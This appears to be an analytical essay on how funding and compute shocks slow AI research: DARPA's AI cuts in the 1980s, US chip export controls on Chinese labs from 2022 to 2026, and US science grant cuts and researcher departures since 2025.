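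| 1988 | 36.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 86.0 |

DARPA's contribution fell by $8 million in 1988, while that of the civilian agencies rose by $8.5 million. This may be a coincidence, since civilian funding had been rising every year. Total funding for basic research stayed about level that year, and researchers who lost DARPA contracts could apply elsewhere. The deepest part of Schwartz's cut came after the last year in the table. His superior, Craig Fields, restored much of the money for basic AI in 1991, but the DARPA budget line that contained it then fell from $35 million to $22 million by 1996. Strategic Computing wound down without being formally cancelled and was over by 1993.

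Counts of people are harder to find. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees. There is also no estimate of how many students never started because the money had gone.

According to Haigh, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often in 2010 as at the peak in the 1980s. Yet the number of American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. This was partly because rules on patenting algorithms loosened and partly because companies were building AI methods into ordinary software. Researchers were also avoiding the name, so counting mentions of "artificial intelligence" exaggerates the field's decline.

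### The decline that researchers predicted

In 1984, at the height of the boom, a panel at the main American AI conference discussed how it might end. Later accounts often credit two of the speakers, Roger Schank and a colleague named McDermott, with describing a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders withdraw and serious research stops. If they are right, this was an early description of a self-reinforcing decline, similar to the loop between investment and capability in today's industry.

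In *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), a discussion published with Waldrop and other colleagues, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he considered unlikely. Strategic Computing and the Japanese project would fail, every start-up would go bankrupt, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for AI.

Schank, also of Yale, worried about big companies that were setting up AI groups with barely trained staff. He expected that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials, who would then cut unrelated research. He gave the press no part in this, calling it "completely and utterly irrelevant". He also thought the boom was already damaging research, because companies were hiring the people who would otherwise have worked on the hard problems. An official had told him that DARPA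 had more money for science than scientists to spend it on.

John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who had designed XCON, doubted the whole argument. He expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep buying whatever worked. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, was even less worried. The agency had dropped its speech research in the 1970s but kept most of its AI programme, and he put the chance of a repeat at "nil", just over three years before Schwartz's cuts began.

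Events came close to Drew McDermott's worst case, but Schank's mechanism explains only part of them. Cheaper workstations ruined the Lisp-machine makers, regardless of opinions about AI. Schwartz had his own technical objections, and Congress was pressing DARPA for products. Government and industry did influence each other to some extent. Strategic Computing had attracted venture capital, and its contractors then missed their milestones, which made AI harder to sell. But the decline didn't perpetuate itself indefinitely, since Fields's decision to restore basic funding is difficult to explain if each cut simply led to the next.

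### Did the cuts delay AI?

Speech recognition is a fairly clear example of a funding cut. DARPA spent $3 million a year on it from 1971 and set targets for a system that could understand connected speech. A Carnegie Mellon program came close to the targets and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to run the tests. DARPA ended the project after five years without the follow-on it had planned, and didn't fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

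Two of the project's doctoral students, James and Janet Baker, had meanwhile taken their statistical method to IBM. Their research survived the cut because IBM paid for it. The method recognised a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but a mainframe needed about an hour to decode one sentence. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released a dictation program for personal computers with a 23,000-word vocabulary. The wait for fast computers lasted much longer than the gap in DARPA's funding, and more grants in 1976 would not have made desktop machines fast enough.

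Neural networks are a harder test because they are the basis of deep learning and spent years out of favour. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Frank Rosenblatt built early neural networks called perceptrons with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, and nobody yet knew how to train networks with several. Funding was scarce through the 1970s and early 1980s. Interest revived in the mid-1980s through the work of John Hopfield, David Rumelhart and others, and through backpropagation, which makes it possible to train many layers by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error.

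The textbooks of this period offer some evidence for lost cohorts. Haigh found that Patrick Winston's, the most widely used of the early ones, never mentioned neural networks, and that Elaine Rich's, from 1983, dismissed them in two sentences. Students who learned AI from these books had little reason to study neural networks, and those who did had few teachers. When a field loses a generation of students, it also has fewer people to supervise the next one.

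However, the timing of neural networks' decline does not fit the funding cuts very well. Neural networks lost support because of a scientific dispute, while DARPA was still generously funding the rival approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Lighthill's report favoured computer models of the brain, and when Schwartz cut AI funding in the late 1980s, he started a new programme for neural networks. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, argues more generally that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches left room for new ones. Neural networks suffered because a handful of funders and laboratories agreed on what AI was. With a larger budget, the same funders might have supported more expert systems.

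Researchers continued the work under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the present boom. Its training on more than a million labelled photographs took about six days on two graphics chips made for video games. If the computation available at a given price doubled every two years, the same training would have taken about six months in 2002 and about 135 years in 1986. So a larger, better-funded field might have reached this result several years earlier if someone had collected the photographs, but it could not have done so in the 1980s.

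The growth models suggest an even smaller delay. Suppose that research on neural networks had stopped completely from 1970 to 1985, and that experiment compute doubled every two years throughout. With λ at 0.5, the equation for methods gives a remaining delay of less than a month in 2012, because experiments in the 1970s used far less compute than those in the 2000s. But the equation does not include the number of researchers, so it assumes that the field resumed at the size it would have had anyway. If the argument about lost cohorts is right, the field was smaller than that. A delay of several years would have to come from missing people and neglected ideas. That seems possible for neural networks, though the cuts were probably not the main cause.

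### Private money in 2026

For decades DARPA paid for most American AI research, so one official could change the direction of the field. Nobody in government has that power over today's frontier labs. In 2024 OpenAI spent well over the entire cost of DARPA's Strategic Computing program on research compute, even after adjusting for inflation. The labs also have paying customers, which AI research mostly lacked in the 1970s.

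Expert-system companies failed despite having paying customers, and today's labs still depend on investors' confidence. In 1988, civilian agencies could make up for an $8 million cut by DARPA, but they could not replace billions in private spending now, and American agencies have been cutting research grants since 2025. Researchers would also find it harder to continue their work quietly under another name, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre, while in the 1990s they could study neural networks on an ordinary workstation.

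The biggest difference between those declines and a future one may be who pays for better hardware. Computers kept improving through both earlier declines because banks, offices and families kept buying them, so AI researchers got faster machines without having to fund their development. AI companies are now among the largest customers for advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop faster ones, and the growth in compute that helped AI recover from its earlier setbacks would slow.

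## American chip controls and Chinese AI since 2022

Since 2022, Chinese labs have had skilled researchers and money to spend, but the American government has restricted the chips they can buy. It can do this because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips, and because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with equipment from the United States and its allies. The labs' situation is almost the opposite of that in the 1990s, when AI researchers who lost a grant could still buy a faster computer every few years.

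### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad rule on October 7, 2022. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes it as a ban on exporting to China any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, from 2020. The rule was meant to keep China from amassing the enormous numbers of chips that large models require. Parallel controls on chipmaking equipment made it harder for Chinese factories to replace the missing imports.

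The first rule covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with each other. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for China, which matched its leading H100 in most calculations but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That ended sales of the H800, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

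The next big change came in December 2024, when BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect and the United States also began to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration never enforced.

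In December 2025 the Trump administration reversed the policy and announced that it would license sales to China of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register in January, limited shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half of the shipments to American customers and required buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users.

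Chinese companies could meanwhile rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to deliver advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

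*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement if the monthly reports are filed.

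The threshold equals about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*), which is small for training. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP in total. On 750 H800s, the same run would have taken five months instead of two, and frontier models now need far more compute than V3 did. A lab could still spread small experiments over several unconnected data centres, so the rule should hurt large training runs most.

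### How a shortage reaches research

Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips and uses 2,000 for final training runs, 4,000 for experiments and 4,000 for serving customers. If it lost half of them, stopping every experiment would free only 4,000, so it would also have to train more slowly or turn customers away. In practice it would probably do some of each.

Each choice has a different cost. Fewer experiments slow the improvement of methods, and turning customers away reduces revenue. With half the chips, a training run of a given size takes about twice as long, unless the lab accepts a smaller model. Small labs probably have less room to protect their training runs, because final runs seem to take a larger share of their research spending. (The tenfold cut in the earlier simulations was a much larger loss than this one.)

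Chinese companies have reported nearly all of these effects. DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently, by McGuire's account, in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to regain its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The November rule has slowed training at Tencent, the internet company that develops the Hunyuan models, but has not yet affected its cloud revenue or the serving of its existing models. This is roughly what one would expect from a threshold that exempts small rentals.

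### The ways around the controls

Chinese labs have always relied on more than the chips they could legally import at the time. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes estimates that Chinese-made chips, chips imported under licence or before the controls, and chips that arrived in breach of the rules each provide roughly a third of the AI computing power inside China. The estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggled chips.

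The evidence on smuggling is indirect. Malaysia's exports of servers to China rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct chip sales, and the servers were so expensive that they almost certainly contained AI chips. The trade seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, either because enforcement improved or because smugglers got better at hiding shipments. Prices for controlled chips inside China have risen, which fits improved enforcement better, although growing demand would also raise them.

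Buying compute in advance protects a company only if it owns the chips. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's results, reports that the company went from 58.2 billion yuan in net cash to 13.7 billion in net debt within one quarter as it bought compute. Its prepayments came to about 86 billion yuan, or $12 billion. After the November rule, Tencent had to give up some of its prepaid computing contracts. The American government would have found it much harder to take away chips installed in Tencent's own Chinese data centres.

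Renting chips abroad was especially important for Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models. Cornelißen, citing the news site The Information, writes that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Moonshot is now trying to rent more capacity in Europe, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The rule applies worldwide, so renting in Europe won't avoid it unless Moonshot stays below the threshold or the suppliers get licences.

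Domestic chips are the most durable way around the controls, but also the slowest. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips, and it markets a 384-chip system to compete with Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Z.ai, a Beijing lab, has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips. A good result would show that these chips can train a strong model, but not that China can make enough of them.

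Labs can also use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which reduces the computation needed. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large.

Distillation saves a lab the chips and staff time it would need to produce its own training examples. Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in September 2026. OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, the working they produce before answering. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader quickly, but it requires a leader whose answers the follower can still get.

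### The shortfall in compute

McGuire estimated China's production of AI computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each, using performance figures from Nvidia and Huawei's 2025 roadmaps. Based on those figures, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and was projected to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's planned chips for 2026 are weaker than its 910C, possibly because China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, struggles to make powerful chips without the newest equipment.

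The number of AI chips China makes is harder to establish. The Commerce Department expected it to make 200,000 in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make processors for up to 1.5 million chips but had enough high-bandwidth memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000. TSMC had also illicitly made nearly three million processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so some of the chips counted as Chinese in 2025 may contain processors made in Taiwan.

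To avoid understating Huawei's output, McGuire used production figures well above the public estimates, with 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire assumed Nvidia would make 4.5 million in 2025 and 50% more each year after that. Huawei's output of computing power would then be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With more moderate assumptions, it starts below 3% and falls to 1%. The calculation leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers and the chips Google designs for itself, so it doesn't give the total for either country.

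According to a broader estimate reported by EconoTimes, about 70% of the world's AI computing power already in use is in the United States and 10% is in China. If a third of China's share runs on Chinese chips, those chips supply about 3% of the world total, which is compatible with McGuire's figures.

These ratios can be converted into a time lag. McGuire estimates that compute for frontier training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. If Chinese and American compute both grew at that rate and both countries used the same methods, China's lag would be the time compute takes to grow by a factor equal to the American advantage.

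| Comparison | American advantage | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute in each country, 2026 | 7-fold | 16 months |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2025 | 20-fold | 25 months |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2027 forecast | 50-fold | 33 months |

The lower two rows show what would happen if China had only Huawei's chips. The delay would then grow by about four months a year (a growth effect). A constant sevenfold disadvantage would instead cause a fixed delay of 16 months (a level effect).

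### The gap in capability

The measured gap between Chinese and American models is much shorter than any delay in the table. In January 2026, Epoch AI compared scores on its Capabilities Index and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Raschka put the gap at about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026.

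The estimates of a seven-month gap and a three-month gap are based on different tests and cover different models, so they do not show that the gap has shrunk. They do suggest that four years of controls have not produced the lag of a year or more that would be expected from compute alone.

Distillation, chips rented abroad and published methods probably explain much of the difference. Published methods let Chinese labs skip the failed experiments behind them. Comparing national chip totals may also mislead, because American companies use a large part of their chips to serve customers, and a Chinese lab can catch up with one model by concentrating its chips on a single training run. The measured gap could therefore widen quickly if Chinese labs lost several of these aids together, and two of them came under pressure at once in late 2026.

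### The delays of November 2026

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous insiders, reported that the model was late. One insider blamed the delay partly on American labs' better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai was hoping to finish the model by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

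Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months. It expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027. The November rule doesn't cut off all of that compute, since it permits small rentals and BIS can grant licences for large ones. Constantin reports that distillation safeguards had already slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company had turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy.

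Tencent has publicly given the clearest example of a delay due to chips. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), the company had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model every two months on average in 2026, but expects the next one to take longer because of chip restrictions. It gave no release date.

| Model | Effect of distillation defences | Effect of the chip rule |
|---|---|---|
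| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | Part of the slip from November to the end of the year | A possible further slip into 2027 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Slower work already, by an unknown amount | Six months or more, if all overseas compute goes |
| Tencent's next Hunyuan | None reported | A longer training time, of unknown length |

The chip rule took effect on November 19 and gave existing data centres until February, so it can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was not ready in November. Most of the delay that people attribute to chips has not happened yet. Insiders at a company that is behind schedule may also prefer to blame Washington or a competitor rather than their own engineering.

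The two causes also reinforce each other. A lab that can no longer distil from Claude has to generate more training data itself, which takes compute, and losing compute gives a lab more reason to distil. The combined delay may therefore be longer than the sum of the two separate delays.

A longer interval between releases increases the average measured gap even if each new model is no further behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot launched every major model two months behind and released nothing in between, its average lag would be five months with a six-month interval and eight months with a twelve-month one. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months, which is close to the second figure. Interim versions such as K3.1 Pro would reduce the average.

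### Do the controls help China in the long run?

McGuire argues that the controls hold China back more every year. Even on generous assumptions, China's output of AI compute grows by a roughly constant amount each year, while demand for it multiplies. Selling H200s to China would relieve the shortage. Three million in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

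Others argue that chip shortages will push China to develop competing suppliers. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the tighter rules to reduce access to chips in the short term but strengthen Beijing's push to develop its own. 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American embargo would slow AI down but domestic supply would catch up. The Trump administration approved H200 sales to China partly because it feared Huawei was becoming a serious rival to Nvidia.

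McGuire's evidence suggests that Chinese chipmakers are limited by production capacity rather than by a lack of customers. Huawei already can't make enough 910Cs to meet demand, and it has had more processors than memory to go with them. Keeping Nvidia out of China would therefore do little for Chinese chipmakers in the short term, because they could fill few of the extra orders. The argument that it would strengthen the Chinese industry is better over ten years, since guaranteed sales can pay for research on equipment and memory. Huawei's roadmap ends in 2028, so it offers little evidence about that longer period.

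It is also unclear how much of this incentive comes from American policy. Beijing refused to let in H20 chips that Washington was willing to sell. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If Beijing was instead protecting its own chipmakers, they would have had a sheltered market even without the controls, and the controls account for less of their growth.

DeepSeek's work gives some support to the claim that labs become more efficient when compute is scarce, but people often conclude too much from it. The growth equations already include this effect, and they still predict that the lab with less compute will reach each level of capability later. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American labs can apply them to far more chips. Efficiency would close the gap only if Chinese labs found better methods faster than their rivals could copy them, and DeepSeek's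 complaints about compute suggest that its researchers don't expect this.

The short-term slowdown therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain. McGuire has the stronger case for the next two or three years, but neither side has much evidence beyond that. The controls could also slow research outside China if Beijing retaliated. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted by EconoTimes, thinks Beijing might restrict rare earths, a group of metals whose processing China dominates.

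### Evidence that could separate the two effects

The November rule's effects should be easier to test than those of earlier rules, because it affects some Chinese labs much more than others. Moonshot rents its training compute abroad, while Z.ai has part of a data centre in China and DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of its training. American defences against distillation affect all three to some degree. If Moonshot falls behind the other two after the grace period ends in February 2027, the rule is the most likely cause. The lag would level off within a few years if Moonshot's compute is cut only once, but would keep growing if its compute also grows more slowly afterwards.

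The rule's timing may also help, because alarm at Chinese progress may not have been the only trigger. Stan notes that the rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. If the scandal hastened the rule, the rule's date depended less on how quickly Chinese models were improving.

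The effects of the controls should appear in chip prices before they appear in AI models. The Business Times reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If rental prices outside China stay low while chip prices inside China keep rising, the controls are limiting Chinese access to chips. In that case, they may also speed up American labs slightly by leaving them more chips to rent, so a wider gap between the two countries would overstate how much China had slowed.

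The growth rate of China's own chip production, measured as the number of finished chips with memory multiplied by their performance, is the most useful evidence of the long-term effect. If that rate stays below the growth of frontier training compute, about fourfold a year, domestic supply is falling further behind even if annual increases look impressive. A few years of faster growth would support Lau's prediction, especially if the growth relied on Chinese-made equipment and memory. Researchers would still have to estimate how quickly the industry would have grown if Chinese companies had been free to buy from Nvidia all along.

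## American science cuts and the departure of researchers since 2025

Since 2025 the American government has been cutting research grants and restricting visas, which reduces the supply of researchers to American universities and, through them, to American labs. Labs may not notice the shortage for years, because many of those affected are still students. The chip controls, by contrast, limited the compute of labs that had plenty of researchers, and a lab that loses chips notices within months.

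### Budgets and grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, including computer science. President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut its budget by more than half. Congress refused the first time and gave it $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. That was almost as much as the $8.83 billion of the year before. The second request appears in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026):

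| | 2025 plan | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's regular budget | $8,826 million | $3,963 million | −55% |
| Computing directorate | $933 million | $346 million | −63% |
| AI, across all directorates | $965 million | $655 million | −32% |
| Graduate students supported | 40,200 | 13,000 | −68% |
| Share of research proposals funded | 18% | 7% | −11 points |

The AI and computing rows overlap, because the computing directorate pays for some of the AI research. AI would lose less than most fields, and its share of the budget would rise from 11% to 17%, but NSF would still spend $310 million a year less on it. Congress has until December 11 to decide on the budget. A House committee approved $7 billion in May, a 20% cut, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*,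 reports that senators prefer a modest increase.

Although Congress protected the 2026 budget, NSF made far fewer grants. Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had awarded 6,200 by mid-September, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier, which was already down from more than 10,000 in each of the previous four years. Ross (2026) found in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* that NSF had last made so few awards in 1985.

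New NSF grants fell less in computing than in most fields. Agarwal (2026), in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, counted 474 new grants from the computing directorate by July 5, 2026, 43% below the 2021 to 2024 average for that date. NSF as a whole was 63% below its average. NSF made many of its awards later in the summer, which narrowed the overall gap, so the final shortfall in computing is probably smaller than 43% too.

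The grant cancellations of 2025 hardly affected computer science. Peter Brass, who used to run NSF's programme for theoretical computer science, estimates in *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director* (2026) that the cancellations hit about 2% of awards outside education and social science, and that NSF restored perhaps a third of those.

### Fewer grants from a similar budget

This is partly because NSF put about $1 billion of its 2026 budget into a central account that its ordinary programmes cannot use. According to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Nature, an NSF employee said most of that money would go to a new programme for fields such as advanced materials and AI. NSF has also lost staff. Brass says it has hired nobody since the administration took office and that the remaining programme directors are overworked.

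Another cause is that NSF now usually pays the full amount of a grant at the start, whereas it used to spread many grants over several years. Suppose an agency has $300 million a year and makes 500 new grants annually, each paying $200,000 a year for three years. If it starts paying new grants in full, it still owes $200 million on older grants in the first year, so the remaining $100 million covers only 167 new ones. It can afford 333 in the second year and 500 again in the third. Over the first two years it makes 500 fewer grants than it would have, which is one year's worth, and the shortfall then stops growing. NSF's loss should be smaller because it already paid some grants in full before the change.

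The accounting change therefore has a one-time effect, while a lasting budget cut would reduce the number of grants every year. NSF can also carry unspent money into the next fiscal year, so some of the grants missing in 2026 may come late. But young researchers can't always wait. Agarwal describes one who had to let go of a senior postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after a doctorate) because two grants that NSF had promised never arrived. At one university, successful proposals now take 395 days on average.

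NSF funded a record 2,599 new graduate fellows in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before. The fellowships directly protect some of the best students, but most graduate students in science depend on their supervisors' grants or on teaching.

### The administration's case

White House spokesperson Liz Huston told the Associated Press that Trump was "ending waste" and that keeping America's lead in innovation meant "funding real science" (*Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*, 2026). NSF says it now concentrates on larger and longer grants. One of its new programmes, X-Labs, offers $1.5 billion to independent teams for problems that universities and companies find hard to tackle (Van Deelen, *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*, 2026).

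This reply is partly convincing for AI, because experiments have become expensive and one large grant may buy more useful research than ten small ones that pay for hardly any compute. Boyle (2026), in *Inside U.S. labs at a moment of fear—and unexpected promise*, also found reasons for optimism in some fields, including AI. The reply is much weaker as a defence of the slowdown in grants. Agarwal reports that some universities received no money for proposals that NSF's own reviewers had scored highly, and van Deelen's sources suspect that NSF cut ordinary programmes mid-year to pay for X-Labs.

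Fewer and larger grants also make funding depend more on the judgement of a few officials, as in the 1970s, when neural networks fell out of favour. NSF expects to make 2,900 competitive awards in 2027 instead of 7,400, and the administration wants its political appointees to have more control over which proposals are funded. A stopgap funding bill paused the new grant-making rules (Kovac, 2026, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*), but the pause depends on that temporary law, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

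### Visas

Foreign-born students earn nearly half of American doctorates in science and engineering, according to AAU, the association of leading research universities, so immigration rules can affect AI research as much as grants do. In June 2025 Trump stopped most new visas, including student visas, for citizens of twelve countries. One was Iran, which has long sent many engineering students to the United States. In September 2025 Trump added a $100,000 fee for new petitions for the H-1B visa, which companies and universities use to employ skilled foreigners. The government later explained that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who changed from another visa, which spared most foreign graduates of American universities.

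The fee initially covered companies, universities, hospitals and research institutes. ITIF's *America's Competitive Advantage Depends on Retaining Scientific Talent* notes that the Department of Homeland Security has proposed a rule that would generally exempt all of them except companies. The exemption would make a big difference to universities, because NSF's average research grant pays $192,400 a year and the $100,000 fee for one foreign postdoc would use up more than half of that. Companies would still have to pay. A frontier lab that hired a hundred people from abroad would owe $10 million, or about 0.2% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The frontier labs can easily afford this, but small AI companies would find the fee harder to pay.

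### Intentions and departures

The best-known evidence on departures comes from biomedicine. In March 2025, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur asked doctoral students and postdocs about their plans and how they would have answered six months earlier (*Before the Exodus?*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2026). The share who expected to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%, and the share who expected to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%.

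Both falls are large, but the survey has weaknesses. The team wrote to more than 13,000 people and 916 replied (about 7%). People who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have remembered their earlier mood as better than it was. According to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), the team found no such bias among the roughly one quarter of respondents who had answered an earlier survey. However, the earlier survey covered only their satisfaction with having pursued a doctorate, so this comparison doesn't test how accurately they recalled their plans to stay. Sadun also acknowledges that people often don't act on their intentions.

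Physicists provide better evidence, because the American Institute of Physics asks new PhDs every winter where they live. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29% of the foreign citizens who graduated in the 2024–25 academic year were abroad the following winter, up from 16% a year earlier, the largest jump in 30 years of records. Among American citizens, the share rose from about 5% to almost 12% over two years. The institute didn't ask why people had left, and some may have taken temporary jobs and may come back.

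Neither group consists of AI researchers. Mulvey's figures are probably more relevant because AI labs hire many physicists, but AI researchers have better-paid alternatives inside the United States than almost any other scientists. They would therefore probably leave universities more often than other scientists, but leave the country less often. The Associated Press found that nobody could measure how many scientists had left in total, and it mostly described individuals. The one closest to AI is Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who left Berkeley in 2026 to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

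### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

Ordinary departures are poor evidence of how much losing a scientist matters, because good scientists tend to leave departments that are already declining. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) avoided this problem by studying two disasters that had little to do with the quality of anyone's research. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none, depending on whom they happened to employ. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others.

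Waldinger compared the departments' scientific output before and after each loss. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered it by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end. Losing star scientists did the most damage, partly because they had attracted other good researchers to the department.

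A department that has lost its best people also loses the students and colleagues who would have joined them, which weakens the next group of professors. In the growth models, by contrast, everyone returns when the interruption ends, and the lab makes up for its missing experiments within a few years.

Waldinger's numbers should not be applied directly to American AI, for two reasons. First, the Nazi dismissals removed entire groups of established scientists within a few years, while most of the Americans in the recent figures are early-career researchers who chose to leave. Second, a physicist in the 1930s needed far less equipment than an AI researcher does today. A modern department that kept all its staff but lost its chips might do worse than one that lost a tenth of its staff and a tenth of its chips.

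Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists produced about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, and that about 5% of the most prolific scientists published with a foreign affiliation. The war also damaged 22% of the top universities, so the fall in papers has several causes.

### Suspicion without dismissal

A government can reduce research without dismissing researchers or cutting their funding. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund American medical research, began to investigate scientists who had failed to disclose foreign support, mostly from China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared how the records of two groups of American life scientists changed after 2018. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and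 2014, and the second was 78,086 who had worked only with partners in other countries.

Scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1% fewer papers than expected from the other group, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. By July 2021 the known investigations involved only 214 scientists, so most of those 35,140 people had never been investigated. In interviews, scientists said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners and had lost access to students from China.

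The pandemic began soon after the investigations and may have hurt collaboration with China more than with other countries. Jia and colleagues point out that the decline started in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners. The pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, but the exact size of the investigations' effect remains uncertain. The data also end in 2021, too early to show the effect of projects that scientists decided not to start.

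Such suspicion could affect AI more than the life sciences, because Chinese-born researchers do much of the AI research in American universities and labs. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many had considered leaving the country or giving up on federal grants, according to an Associated Press story on ABC 17 News.

### From universities to frontier labs

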